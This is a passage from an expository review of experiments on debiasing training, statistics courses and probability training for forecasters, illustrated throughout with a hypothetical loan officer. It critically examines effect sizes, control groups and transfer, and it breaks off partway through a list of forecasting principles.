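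Random assignment does allow a fair comparison of the game with the video. In the first experiment, bias scores fell by 46 percent after the game and 19 percent after the video. Eight weeks later, they were 35 and 20 percent below where they had started, so the game's lead shrank from about 28 percentage points to 15. In the second experiment, the lead was about 6 points at first and 4 after twelve weeks, and the later difference was not quite significant. Personal feedback and practice may explain the advantage, as Morewedge and colleagues suggest, but the game also lasted twice as long as the video, which could also explain it.

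One result counts against teaching people only to recognize biases. Right after the first experiment's training, people who had watched the video scored higher than people who had played the game at identifying biases and telling them apart (69 out of 100 against 59), but they committed the biases more often. If Ana's course ends with a quiz on the names of biases, her grade will be weak evidence about her loan decisions.

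The researchers also checked whether the training transferred to kinds of problem the game hadn't taught. The test included six kinds that elicit confirmation bias, and the game taught only three. Right after playing, people had improved about equally on both sets (d = 0.78 for the taught kinds and 0.79 for the others). After eight weeks, the effects were 0.24 for the taught kinds and 0.65 for the others, although the difference was not significant once the researchers adjusted for starting scores. People may have learned a principle that they could apply to unfamiliar problems. But practice with the tests would also improve scores on untaught problems, and without an untrained group nobody can separate the two effects.

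Some of the researchers had designed the games. The researchers declared their sample sizes to the sponsor in advance, and an independent team confirmed the analysis. These checks make calculation errors unlikely, but they can't make up for the missing control group.

### An unannounced test

The only experiment on transfer that met Korteling and colleagues' standard used the same game. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019, *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*) offered it to graduate business students at HEC Paris as free training in managerial decisions. The students also had to solve a business case in one of their regular courses, taught by other staff, and nobody told them it was connected to the training.

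In the case, the student leads a car-racing team and must decide whether to enter a race. The engine has failed in some earlier races, but the potential rewards favor racing if another failure is unlikely. One graph shows the temperatures at which the engine failed, which reveal no clear pattern on their own. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, shows the temperatures of the races without a failure. Students who compare the two can see that the engine is almost certain to fail on a day as cold as race day. The case is modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*.

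The racing case has little in common with the game's exercises. In one exercise, a cake made with margarine, honey and brown flour instead of the usual ingredients has turned out well, and the player must find out whether the honey was responsible. Many people want to bake another cake with honey, but the game teaches them to leave out the honey and keep everything else the same. To apply this lesson to the racing case, a student would have to realize, without a hint, that the races without a failure matter as much as those with one.

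Of the 182 students who had played the game before the case, 58.8 percent chose to race, which was the worse option. Of the 108 who had not yet played it, 72.2 percent did. The article originally reported that trained students were 29 percent less likely to make this choice, but its own figures give a smaller number:

72.2 − 58.8 = 13.4 percentage points
13.4 / 72.2 = 0.186, or about 19 percent

The publisher's abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* now gives the figure as 19 percent. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the school would have to train seven or eight students to change one decision. With samples of this size, the true difference could plausibly be from about 2 to 25 percentage points. A standard conversion gives an effect size of about 0.33, much closer to the pooled average than to the effects in the table above.

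But the groups may not have been alike. Students chose their own sessions from a schedule spread over 20 days, rather than being assigned at random, and those whose session came before the case counted as trained. If careful students tended to choose early sessions, the trained group would have more of them and would do better on the case even if the game were useless. The untrained group also included 22 students who had signed up for a session but never attended.

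Sellier and colleagues checked whether early sign-ups explained the result. It changed little when they left out the absentees, or when they adjusted for grades and for scores on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers. They also ran a separate comparison of the 94 students who had played within three days of the case, before or after. Because these students had picked nearly the same dates, they should have differed less in how organized they were. Of those who played before the case, 48.0 percent chose to race, compared with 72.7 percent of those who played after it. If early sign-ups explained the original result, the difference should have shrunk in this group, but it grew. This makes selection a less likely explanation, although 94 students is a small sample and the groups could still have differed in other ways.

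The evidence on retention is weaker. Of the students who had played no more than 11 days before the case, 56.8 percent chose to race, compared with 63.2 percent of the 57 who had played about six or seven weeks before it. The researchers found no significant difference between these groups and concluded that the effect had not faded. But with only 57 students, the difference between 63.2 percent and the untrained group's 72.2 percent could also be due to chance, so the effect may have lasted or may have mostly gone.

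Trained students might also have become more cautious without reasoning any better, and in this case the cautious choice was the right one. The researchers tested for this by adjusting for how confident students were in their answers, and the effect remained, though it was only just significant. However, a student can be very confident that playing safe is wise. A second case in which the evidence favored racing would have been a better check.

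Korteling and colleagues are harsher. They say the training transferred in about 19 percent of the students, which they consider too few to matter, but they misread the figure. The 19 percent is a relative reduction, and the difference was about 13 students in every 100. They also suspect that the students learned only a "trick," which was to look for evidence against a hypothesis when they have one to test, and that their broader tendency to favor their own beliefs stayed the same. This may be why reviewers can find confirmation bias so hard to shift while particular trials report success. Still, a trick that people use without prompting, weeks later and on an unfamiliar problem, is a reasoning method, and Ana would be better off with it. But she shouldn't expect it to correct how she remembers past loans or reads an ambiguous application.

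### Training the experts

Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested training on people whose work resembles Ana's but has higher stakes. Every five years, experts estimate the chances and consequences of floods, pandemics, terrorism and other dangers for a European government that the researchers agreed not to name. At the conference that concluded one assessment, the researchers recruited 71 analysts, more than half of all those in the country. They also recruited 118 master's students in related subjects.

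The participants filled in a questionnaire, heard a 15-minute lecture on biases, took a break, and worked through the racing case together. Here the case was part of the training. They then filled in a second questionnaire with similar questions. Half of each group got the two sets of questions in the opposite order, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the results. Confirmation bias fell by similar amounts among analysts and students. The analysts showed less of it than the students from the start, even on questions unrelated to national risks, which the researchers had not expected.

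The researchers call this an experiment, but everyone got the training, and no comparison group spent the same hour on something else. They compared analysts with students, and each person with themselves an hour or so earlier. People may have done better the second time because they had practiced on similar questions, as apparently happened with viewers of the unrelated video in Rhodes's experiment. They had also just heard a lecture about the error the questions tested for, so they may have been warier than they would be at work. The second questionnaire came in the same session, so it couldn't measure retention. The analysis also left out fifteen of the analysts, several of them because they could attend only part of the session.

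In this trial, mentioned earlier, people's bias blind spots shrank slightly on average, but changes in them were almost unrelated to changes in confirmation bias. The correlation was below 0.1 in both groups, perhaps partly because the questionnaires were short and somewhat unreliable, which pushes correlations toward zero.

### A semester of practice

The largest and longest-lasting effects come from a much longer course. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, studied a semester-long class in critical thinking at an American university. Among much else, the class taught five rules:

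- Don't infer a cause from a correlation alone.
- Expect extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones (regression to the mean).
- Ignore costs that can't be recovered (sunk costs).
- Compare an option with the best alternative (opportunity costs).
- Don't expect independent events, such as coin flips, to even out (the gambler's fallacy).

The teaching had two phases. In the commitment phase, the teacher introduced each rule with a case that almost everyone gets right. To teach opportunity costs, for example, the teacher described someone who can pick one of three envelopes, finds $5 in the first, and takes it without looking in the others. Students could see the mistake, state the rule in their own words and defend it in front of the class. They then got a short rhyme to help them remember the rule, such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses" for regression to the mean.

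The recognition phase lasted for the rest of the semester. The teacher kept presenting harder cases, with the rules mixed together, so students had to work out which one applied. A student who rejected poor evidence that chocolate causes acne might accept equally poor evidence about the death penalty because it fit their politics. The teacher would then remind them of the easy case, and they had to admit breaking a rule they had publicly endorsed. Bishop and colleagues assume that most people already accept these rules and sometimes follow them, but have trouble noticing when one applies. This is a plausible explanation of why Kahneman's textbook team knew the base rate but didn't use it.

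The researchers tested 113 students in this class and 284 in other introductory philosophy courses, at the beginning and end of the semester. In one question, students read that crime in Moldova fell by 3 percent in the two years after a new law. They rated how much reason this gives to conclude that the law reduced crime, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason). A lower rating is better because crime might have fallen without the law.

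The trained students improved greatly on four of the five rules, while the untrained students hardly changed. On the gambler's fallacy, both groups did well from the start, so they had little room to improve. Sixteen months later, 94 of the students answered new questions about the same rules. The table shows the effect sizes at the end of the course for all 397 students, then the trained students' lead in points over the untrained ones among the 94 who took all three tests.

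| Rule | Effect at end of course (d) | Lead before | Lead at end | Lead 16 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 0.91 | −0.22 | 1.94 | 1.59 |
| Regression to the mean | 1.42 | 0.00 | 2.82 | 1.07 |
| Sunk costs | 2.01 | 0.80 | 3.84 | 2.31 |
| Opportunity costs | 1.35 | −0.21 | 3.06 | 2.63 |
| Gambler's fallacy | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

Bishop and colleagues report effects between 0.83 and 1.06 for the four successful rules in this smaller group, but those figures combine all three tests and so include the gains at the end of the course. The last column shows retention more clearly. Students who had taken the class kept most of their lead on causes and opportunity costs but lost more than half of their lead on regression to the mean. Their remaining leads on the four rules are between 0.6 and 1.5 standard deviations. Only 28 of the 94 students had taken the class, so each of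 those estimates could be off by almost half a standard deviation in either direction.

A student could do well on these questions by doubting everything. To check for this, the researchers added two questions in which the evidence was good. One repeated the story about Moldova but added that crime fell by only 1 percent in similar countries without such a law. That comparison gives a fair reason to think the law worked, so a student who had learned the rule should rate this version higher, while one who had merely become suspicious would still rate it low. At the end of the course, the trained students' average rating was 3.97 for this version and 2.73 for the one without a comparison. Untrained students gave 4.24 and 4.65, so they trusted the evidence slightly less when it was better. Trained students also rated the good arguments a little lower than untrained students did, but the gap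 was much larger for the bad arguments. After sixteen months, trained students rated one of two new good arguments at 5.57, against 6.27 for untrained students. General suspicion may therefore explain a small part of the effect, but can't explain most of it. Researchers can separate suspicion from better judgment more precisely, but they need more questions to do it.

This check doesn't address the study's other weaknesses. Students chose their own courses, so those who signed up for critical thinking may have been keener to learn it. The groups started with similar scores, but keen students might still improve faster. The students came from only five classrooms, and one teacher's talent could account for some of the difference. That teacher was also one of the researchers. When he sent students questions in a familiar format sixteen months later, they would have had good reason to recall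 his class.

Because each rule was tested with one question, scores also depend heavily on which question was used. When the researchers replaced a question about a beach house deposit with one about a costly war, untrained students' average on sunk costs fell from 5.38 to 4.17. These students may have learned something in sixteen months, or the new question may have been easier. The trained students answered the same new question, so the comparison between the groups is still fair, but we can't tell how either group would have done on a third question.

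An earlier study at the same university, with 147 students in the critical thinking class and 248 in other courses, makes it less likely that the result was a fluke. It found improvements on the same four rules, and the improvements were still there 19 weeks after the semester. It did not include the questions with good evidence.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The effect on sunk costs, 2.01, is almost eight times the pooled average. Some of the difference is probably real. A student who spends a semester correcting her own mistakes should learn more than one who hears a short lecture. Bishop and colleagues also chose simple rules that most people accept once they see them, while the pooled average includes biases that are harder to teach people to avoid. Swaryandini and colleagues mention that judging probability by resemblance seemed difficult to overcome, although Morewedge and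 colleagues reported some of their largest effects on it.

The tests also differ in how closely they follow the teaching. The class taught that an unrecoverable cost can't be a consideration in favor of an option. The beach house question asked whether a lost deposit is "a factor that weighs in favor of going to the beach." A student who remembers the rule can answer this without having changed how she makes decisions. The racing case didn't include a cue like this, and the effect was about 0.33. Ana's work is much more like the racing case, because nobody will ask her whether a base rate is relevant.

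Answering some of these questions correctly also depends on accepting the teacher's standard. One question described a contract that would lose $50,000 over the next year, and asked how much reason this gives not to sign it. The researchers' answer was little or none, since every alternative might be worse. Someone who assumes she could decline and lose nothing would call it a strong reason, and in ordinary life she would often be right. Some of the students' improvement on opportunity costs may therefore come from learning how their teacher reads such questions. None of these researchers tracked whether people's real decisions turned out better.

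Finally, the most impressive results in any field are likely to include some luck. If forty trials of equally good courses produced forty different estimates, the highest would attract the most attention and would overstate what its course could do. This is regression to the mean, one of the rules that Bishop's students learned. The pooled average corrects for this because it includes the failures too, at least those that researchers published.

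Ana can treat that average as the base rate for courses of this kind. If the bank offers her an afternoon of lectures, she should expect an effect of 0.26 or less on a test, and probably a smaller one on her loans. If it offers months of practice with feedback on realistic applications, she has good reason to expect more. The bank would find it hard to check either estimate with its own experiment. If it trained a random 25 of its 50 loan officers and then tested all 50 once for bias, it would have only about a 15 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.26. It would need about 230 officers in each group to have an 80 percent chance.

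## Does a course in statistics change how people reason outside the classroom?

A statistics course teaches general rules, while training against cognitive biases deals with particular errors. The course mostly uses coins, dice and samples as examples, and its teachers hope that students will notice where else the rules apply. Ana's bank could send its loan officers to a course at a local college, but it would be worth the money only if the officers thought of what they had learned about samples when reading loan applications.

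For more than two thousand years, educators assumed that studying abstract rules improves everyday reasoning, a view called formal discipline. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) traces this view to Plato, who wanted leaders to study arithmetic because he thought it made even dull people quicker. Medieval scholars added logic to the curriculum, and Renaissance humanists added Latin and Greek. As late as 1982, a New York Times article urged high schools to teach both languages because students who had taken them scored 100 points higher on a verbal test. But brighter students are more likely to choose Latin, and better schools are more likely to offer it, so these students might have scored just as well without it.

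Psychologists began disputing the idea in the late nineteenth century. Edward Thorndike trained people on one task and tested them on a similar one. People who had practiced estimating the areas of rectangles, for example, improved little at judging rectangles of another size and shape. He concluded that training the mind means "the development of thousands of particular independent capacities." If he was right, Ana can't learn anything about restaurants from coin flips. Jean Piaget, the most influential student of reasoning in the mid-twentieth century, believed that people do have abstract rules, but that they learn these rules from experience and teachers can do little to help.

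A puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1966 seemed to support the skeptics. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, B, 4 and 7. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to check that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Few people correctly choose A and 7, the only cards that could break the rule. Yet people easily solve the same problem when they have to check that every receipt for more than $20 has a signature on the back. Some psychologists inferred that people have no general rules of logic, only habits that suit familiar situations.

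Richard Nisbett, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, thought his colleagues had been too quick to assume that no rules carry over to new problems, because they had tested only a few kinds, such as those for judging rectangles. He believed that people already have rough versions of some abstract rules and that teachers can improve them.

### Why the second meal disappoints

Nisbett and his colleagues most often studied the law of large numbers, the rule that a larger random sample is likely to resemble its population more closely. *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (Fong, Krantz and Nisbett, 1986) applies it to a businesswoman who often returns to restaurants where her first meal was excellent, and is usually disappointed. She may have been lucky the first time, since one meal is a very small sample of a restaurant's cooking, but most people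 look for another cause, such as a new chef or inflated expectations.

Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose one restaurant in ten is outstanding and serves a superb meal 90 percent of the time, while the rest manage it 30 percent of the time. Out of 100 first visits, 9 would produce a superb meal at an outstanding restaurant (10 × 0.9) and 27 would produce one at an ordinary restaurant (90 × 0.3). So after one superb meal, the chance that the restaurant is outstanding is only 9 in 36, or 25 percent. The chance that the second meal is superb too is

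0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45

The second meal will probably be worse, even though nothing has changed in the kitchen. After three superb meals in a row, there would be a 75 percent chance that the restaurant is outstanding, and the same chance that the fourth meal is superb. Ana faces the same problem when she judges applicants. One interview is like a single meal, while two years of accounts are more like a few hundred meals.

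People reason statistically about some subjects much more than others. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) concluded in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* that people are more likely to do so when they can see clearly what the sample is and how it was produced, when chance plainly plays a part, or when their culture treats the subject as statistical. For example, a slot machine meets all these conditions, while a job interview meets hardly any.

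### Twenty-five minutes with gumballs

In their first experiment, Fong and colleagues tested whether brief training could make people use the law of large numbers more widely. They randomly assigned 347 adults and high school students from the New Jersey suburbs, in small groups, to five conditions.

One group got rule training. They read four pages about samples and populations, then watched an experimenter draw samples of 1, 4 and 25 gumballs from a glass urn in which 70 percent were blue and 30 percent red. The experimenter wrote on a blackboard how far each sample was from the true proportions. This group saw no everyday examples. A second group read three everyday problems with answers that explained how the law of large numbers applied. A third got both kinds of training, which took about 25 minutes. A fourth read only a one-sentence definition of the law with a brief example, and a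 fifth got no training.

Everyone then wrote answers to 18 problems, 15 of which the law was relevant to. In one, a man named Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays better. A coder who didn't know what training each person had received sorted the answers into three classes: those with no statistical idea, such as that the old man might be lying; poor statistical answers, such as that both men's results were luck; and good statistical answers, such as that Keith had played only a few times while the old man had years of results.

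| Training | Answers with a statistical idea | Share of those that were good | Good statistical answers out of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% | 23% |
| One-sentence definition | 44% | 58% | 25% |
| Rule only | 56% | 67% | 37% |
| Worked examples only | 54% | 66% | 35% |
| Rule and examples | 64% | 71% | 46% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Full training doubled the share of good statistical answers, but the definition made no reliable difference, so people needed more than a reminder that the law exists.

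The worked examples were all about things people can measure, such as sports results. They helped just as much with lotteries and with matters of taste, such as choosing a college, although Thorndike's view implied that they would help most with similar problems. A second experiment, with 166 Michigan undergraduates, tested this more thoroughly by giving different groups examples about games of chance, measurable events or personal impressions. In the trained groups, 72 to 81 percent of answers were statistical, compared with 53 percent in the untrained group, and no group had a special advantage on the kind of problem it had studied.

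Whether people thought of statistics at all still depended heavily on the type of problem. In the first experiment, 75 percent of answers about games of chance contained a statistical idea, but only 33 percent of answers about personal impressions did. Once people had thought of statistics, they did about equally well on every type. Ana is therefore likely to have trouble noticing that an interview is a small sample, though she would probably know what to conclude if she did notice.

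People who have just learned a rule may also apply it where it doesn't belong. Fong and colleagues tested this with seven questions where people could wrongly object that a large sample was too small. On four of them, trained people made this mistake no more often than untrained people. On the other three, about 16 percent of trained people made it, compared with 10 percent of untrained people. This increase is small compared with the improvement on other questions. Some of the mistakes came from people who had learned only from the urn, which hadn't taught them when a sample is large enough.

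These two experiments measured transfer under very favorable conditions. People took the test right after the training, with instructions saying that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems. The researchers also chose problems that at least some people could answer statistically without training. They acknowledged that students might have applied the training less to other subjects if the test had come later or if the subjects they studied had been narrower.

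### A telephone survey about baseball

Fong and colleagues then looked at people who had taken real courses. In their third experiment, they gave the restaurant puzzle to four groups, from undergraduates who had never studied statistics to scientists at a research laboratory, nearly all of whom had doctorates. About 5 percent of the untrained undergraduates gave a statistical explanation, compared with 80 percent of the scientists. We can't tell how much of this gap, if any, the courses caused, because scientists differ from undergraduates in many other ways.

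Their fourth experiment dealt with this problem. The researchers randomly picked male students from the class list of a large introductory statistics course at Michigan and telephoned each of them at home in either the first or the last week of the semester. The caller said she was surveying campus opinion about sports. She began with questions about real controversies, and none of the 193 students said they suspected the survey was connected to their course.

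One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A student might say that he stops trying so hard. A statistical answer is that players have good and bad years, and the award goes to someone who has just had an exceptional one. The share of students who gave a statistical answer rose from 16 percent at the start of the course to 37 percent at the end. Another question was why some batters average .450 after two weeks of a season, though nobody has ever kept that up for a whole season. The share giving a statistical answer rose from 50 to 70 percent.

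This is better evidence than the racing case at HEC Paris, because chance decided which students got the early call. The main gap is that nobody surveyed students outside the course, who might have learned something that semester too. The weakest students may also have dropped the course before the later calls.

The course made no difference on two other questions, and the researchers had no explanation for this. One asked whether the better of two squash players should prefer a long or a short tiebreaker, which is a direct application of the law of large numbers. The other asked students to criticize a large study of marriage and athletic performance. The effects on the two baseball questions are about 0.62 and 0.47, using the same conversion that gave 0.33 for the racing case. If the other two effects count as zero, the average of all four is about 0.27, almost the same as the average for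 training against biases.

At the end of the semester, only 38 percent of the statistical answers to the rookie question were good. Since 37 percent of students gave a statistical answer, about 14 percent of all students gave a good one. That was up from about 2 percent at the start, a gain of about one student in eight.

In 1991, Fong and Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers with examples from one subject, then tested them on that subject or a different one, either immediately or two weeks later. On the immediate test, people did as well on the new subject as on the one they had studied. After two weeks, they did better on the subject they had studied, although the training still helped with the other. Researchers who taught the law in ordinary classrooms, to students as young as middle school, also found that the gains carried over to new topics.

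Ploger and Wilson (1991), in *Statistical Reasoning*, accepted that the improvement was statistically significant, but pointed out that even after training, most college students did not apply what they had learned to the test problems. On the rookie question, too, 63 percent of students still gave no statistical answer after the course. A course that changes the reasoning of one officer in five may be worth its price to Ana's bank, but Ana can't assume that it changed her own reasoning.

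Another objection, from the psychologists Lauretta Reeves and Robert Weisberg, was that people may have remembered a worked example and copied its solution instead of learning an abstract rule. People do sometimes reason this way, even when they understand the principle, and a familiar story can lead them to copy the wrong solution. But the people who had seen only gumball examples improved about as much as those who had studied everyday examples, even though a college visit looks nothing like drawing gumballs from an urn. They might have thought of the visit as a handful of gumballs, but anyone who can see that likeness already understands most of the rule.

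### Two years of graduate school

Most people who know a lot of statistics learned it over several years, together with a subject that uses it. Lehman and colleagues tested graduate students in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry at Michigan at the start of their first year and retested many of them two years later. They expected psychology and medicine to change students' reasoning the most, because both fields deal with causes that only sometimes produce their effects.

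The test covered the law of large numbers, regression to the mean and the need for comparison groups. In one question, a mayor defends an unpopular police chief by saying that crime has fallen by 12 percent since he took office. Students had to pick the fact that would most weaken the mayor's argument. The correct answer was that crime had fallen by 18 percent in the two nearest cities of similar size. The remaining questions tested the logic of Wason's cards in various settings, and verbal reasoning.

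Students in all four fields improved slightly in verbal reasoning. In statistical reasoning, the psychology students improved the most and the medical students also improved substantially, while the law and chemistry students showed no significant change. On problems like Wason's, all but the chemistry students improved. Lehman and colleagues suggest that law students get better at these problems because they constantly reason about permissions and obligations, which have the same logical structure as the rule about receipts.

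Students had chosen their own fields, so this study could have the same flaw as the argument for Latin. The researchers ruled out several versions of it. They tested the same students twice, so the psychology students' improvement can't be due to a brighter class. Nearly everyone they contacted in psychology and medicine took the second test. In chemistry, 13 of 31 students had left the program, and those who left had lower admission scores. Their departure should have made the remaining chemistry students look better than the original class, but they didn't improve. Practice with the test doesn't explain the gains either, because 129 other medical students who took it twice, about six weeks apart, did no better the second time.

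Self-selection could still explain the improvement, because people who choose psychology may be more interested in everyday behavior and might have become better at such questions anyway. The scoring could also have favored them. The researchers counted an answer as right if experts in statistics and research methods would endorse it, and psychology students spend two years learning what such experts endorse. The questions were also multiple-choice, so students only had to recognize a good explanation, whereas the baseball fans interviewed by telephone had to think of one.

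In a replication at the University of California, Los Angeles, psychology students improved less than those at Michigan, and the researchers traced this to students in fields such as physiological psychology. Students in social, clinical and similar fields went from 41 percent correct in the first year to 64 percent in the third. The others went from 47 to 36 percent, but there were only eight of them in one year and nine in the other, so the drop could easily be chance. Both groups learn statistics formally, but the first also regularly applies it to the behavior of ordinary people, which may be the part of the training that matters. The researchers split the students this way only after seeing the disappointing overall result, so this explanation is only tentative.

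Fong and colleagues complained that statistics courses concentrate on calculation and neglect the common sense behind it. Meletiou-Mavrotheris and Lee argue in *Teaching Students the Stochastic Nature of Statistical Concepts* that students still have trouble reasoning about chance despite considerable reform of the courses, perhaps because a formal mathematical tradition still shapes the teaching.

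Nisbett offers a different explanation in an essay for *Can Reasoning Be Taught?*, by Callan, Grotzer and colleagues. He thinks teachers succeed with rules people already have an inkling of, such as the law of large numbers, and fail with rules that seem artificial. Undergraduates did not get better at everyday versions of Wason's problem after a course in formal logic, and neither did graduate students after two years of philosophy.

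But his account doesn't fit all the results he reports. Undergraduates who had taken one course in economics were no more likely than others to ignore sunk costs or consider opportunity costs. Yet sessions of less than an hour on these same rules changed how students answered what they were told was an opinion poll two weeks later. The rules were equally natural in both cases, so the difference probably lies in the teaching. The semester-long critical thinking class, which also covered regression to the mean, taught these rules successfully by having students practice spotting them.

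Callan and colleagues also report rare evidence about outcomes. Professors who regularly used cost-benefit rules had higher salaries and bigger raises. Students who used them had higher grades than their admission scores would predict. The student result makes it less likely that intelligence explains the link, but organized people may both earn better grades and think more carefully about costs.

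### Counting people instead of multiplying percentages

Statistics courses also teach Bayes' rule, which Ana needs whenever she combines a base rate with evidence about one applicant. Many people find the rule hard to use, but writing the numbers differently makes it much easier.

Suppose 2 percent of people have a certain disease. A test detects it in 90 percent of those who have it, and wrongly comes out positive for 10 percent of those who don't. How likely is someone with a positive result to have the disease? Bayes' rule gives

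(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 0.155

In a group of 1,000 people, 20 have the disease, and 18 of them test positive. Of the 980 who don't have it, 98 also test positive. So 18 of the 116 people who test positive are ill, which is again 15.5 percent.

Psychologists call these counts natural frequencies. They make the problem easier because they already include the base rate. The number of true positives is small because only twenty people were ill, so nobody has to remember to multiply by 2 percent. This works only if all the counts come from the same thousand people. Someone who reads that the test catches "90 out of 100" ill people and wrongly flags "10 out of 100" healthy ones no longer has the base rate, and may conclude that a positive result is right nine times out of ten.

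In 2001, Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer compared two computer tutorials. One taught people to put probabilities into Bayes' rule, and the other taught them to turn the probabilities into natural frequencies. People who learned to use frequencies did better right after the training and retained more of it. Both groups applied their training to new problems equally well. People may remember the frequency method better because they can reconstruct it by imagining a group of people, while someone who has forgotten part of a formula has no similar way to recover it.

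Problems like these include every number needed for the answer, so they are a fair test of whether people can combine a base rate with other evidence, but not of whether they would think to look one up. Natural frequencies would help Ana use a figure she already has, such as the error rate of the bank's credit check, more than they would help her remember that she needs one.

### Scientists who trust small samples

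Researchers can misjudge small samples despite years of statistics courses. *Can we shift belief in the 'Law of Small Numbers'?* (Bishop, Thompson and Parker, 2022) describes a question that Tversky and Kahneman put to 84 researchers. If an experiment on 20 people has given a significant result, with a z-score of 2.23, how likely is a further group of 10 to give a significant result by itself on a one-tailed test? If the first result was accurate, the smaller group's expected z-score is 2.23 × √(10/20), or about 1.58. It needs 1.645 to be significant, so the chance is slightly below one half. Most of the researchers put it at around 85 percent, and only nine gave a figure between 40 and 60 percent.

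Psychologists' published studies also tended to use samples that were too small. When the psychologist Jacob Cohen examined 70 studies from one journal, he found that on average they had only a 48 percent chance of detecting an effect of medium size. He spent years teaching psychologists how to choose larger samples. Twenty-seven years after his study, Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer found no improvement, and a review that covered studies up to 2011 reached similar conclusions. Researchers also put too much trust in small samples when they answered Tversky and Kahneman's question, where they had no money to save and no paper to publish. This suggests that they didn't use small samples in their studies only because these were cheaper and still led to publications.

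Bishop, Thompson and Parker tried to teach this through experience. They recruited 100 people who had studied a life or social science at university, and had them play a game in which two clouds of dots grew from 10 dots each to as many as 320. Players earned money for judging correctly whether the clouds came from populations with different averages, and could answer at once or wait for more dots. Half the time there was a real difference, but it was small enough (0.3 standard deviations) that the first few dots often pointed the wrong way. Each player had 80 turns and learned after each one whether the answer was right.

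Players got better at the game, and 38 percent said they had learned to wait for larger samples. But they did no better afterward on a quiz with six questions about sample size, however much they had improved at the game. Thorndike would have predicted this result. The study could have missed a small benefit, because it had only about a 43 percent chance of detecting a one-question improvement in a third of the players. If that third had improved by two questions, the chance would have been 91 percent.

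In both the game and the gumball demonstration, people watched samples of different sizes miss the truth by different amounts. But the gumball experimenter also stated the rule and explained what each draw illustrated. The researchers suggest that simulated data may have to be combined with explicit instruction, and Fong's results support this. The tests were different, though, and the quiz may have been harder, since only two people got more than four of the six questions right beforehand.

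### What prompts people to use the rule

How far training carries over depends on how much the test differs from the training. In 2002, the psychologists Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci proposed comparing the two by subject, place, time, purpose, social setting and form, such as writing or speech. They also asked whether people have to realize for themselves that what they learned applies. The table compares the main results on some of these points.

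| Training | Where and when people took the test | Prompt to use the rule | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumballs and examples (Fong and colleagues) | Same session | Told that the law might help | On all types of problem |
| Statistics course (Fong and colleagues) | By telephone at home, in the last week of the course | None | On two questions out of four |
| Graduate school (Lehman and colleagues) | At the university, after two years of study | Right answer among the options | In psychology and medicine |
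| Game with dots (Bishop and colleagues) | Same session | None | None on the quiz |

Thorndike was too pessimistic, because students did apply a rule they had learned in lectures when they discussed baseball by telephone. But none of these researchers observed people making decisions at work, which is where Ana's training would have to carry over. The law of large numbers and the need for a comparison group carried over best, especially when students heard the rule stated and then practiced it on varied cases. Formal logic carried over worst, along with experience with samples that came without an explanation.

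Ana could also change what she sees when she makes a decision. Fong and colleagues wrote a second version of the restaurant puzzle in which a businessman in Japan can't read the menu and orders by dropping a pencil on it. Among undergraduates who had never studied statistics, adding the pencil raised the share of statistical explanations from 5 to 50 percent, a larger gain than a course produced on the rookie question. But without training, students seldom reasoned well about chance. Only about 10 percent of their statistical answers were good, compared with almost 80 percent of the scientists'.

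The bank could use both. Its loan form could include fields for how many months of sales the applicant's figures cover and how many other restaurants the applicant has run. Officers would then see the sample size each time, and those who had taken the course would be more likely to know how to interpret it. A note on the form with the words "remember the law of large numbers" would probably achieve little, since the one-sentence definition didn't help.

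## Does training in probability make forecasts more accurate?

Most of the researchers who taught people to reason better also wrote the tests, so students could sometimes do well by recalling what the teacher wanted to hear. This is harder to do in forecasting, where answers are scored against what later happens. When people estimate the chance that a government will fall by December, nobody knows the answer yet, so the trainer can't build it into the course and the trainee can't guess it from the wording of the question. But a trainer can still show people how to do well under a particular set of scoring rules, and psychologists now disagree about how much this contributed to the best-known result in the field.

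### Experiments inside a tournament

From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, sponsored a forecasting competition between five university teams. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. Its volunteers used a website to give probabilities for world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Questions stayed open for about three months on average, and people could revise their forecasts as often as they liked. The project paid them for taking part, regardless of their accuracy, but showed them their Brier scores and put the best forecasters on a leaderboard.

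*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments of the first two years. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine groups of about 177. The groups combined three kinds of training (none, probability or scenario training) with three ways of working (alone, alone but able to see other people's forecasts, or in a team). Most people who returned for another year kept their assignment, and the researchers randomly assigned the newcomers.

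The volunteers all had a university degree and had completed about two hours of psychological and political tests to take part. Nearly two thirds had done postgraduate work, and 83 percent were men. Loan officers whose manager sends them on a course may be less eager to learn than they were.

### What people learned in under an hour

The first probability training took about 45 minutes and covered five principles with the acronym CHAMP: comparison classes, historical trends, averaging, mathematical models and predictable biases. By the third year, there were ten principles and the acronym was CHAMPS KNOW:

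- Comparison classes: start from how often such things have happened in similar cases.
- Hunt for the right information.
- Adjust the forecast when new evidence arrives, by as much as the evidence deserves.
- Mathematical and statistical models: use them where they exist.
- Post-mortems: after a question closes, work out what went wrong or right.
- Select the questions on which you have an advantage.
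- Know the powerful people involved and what they want.
- Norms: learn the rules and habits of the institutions involved.
- Other perspectives: find out how people with different political views see the matter.
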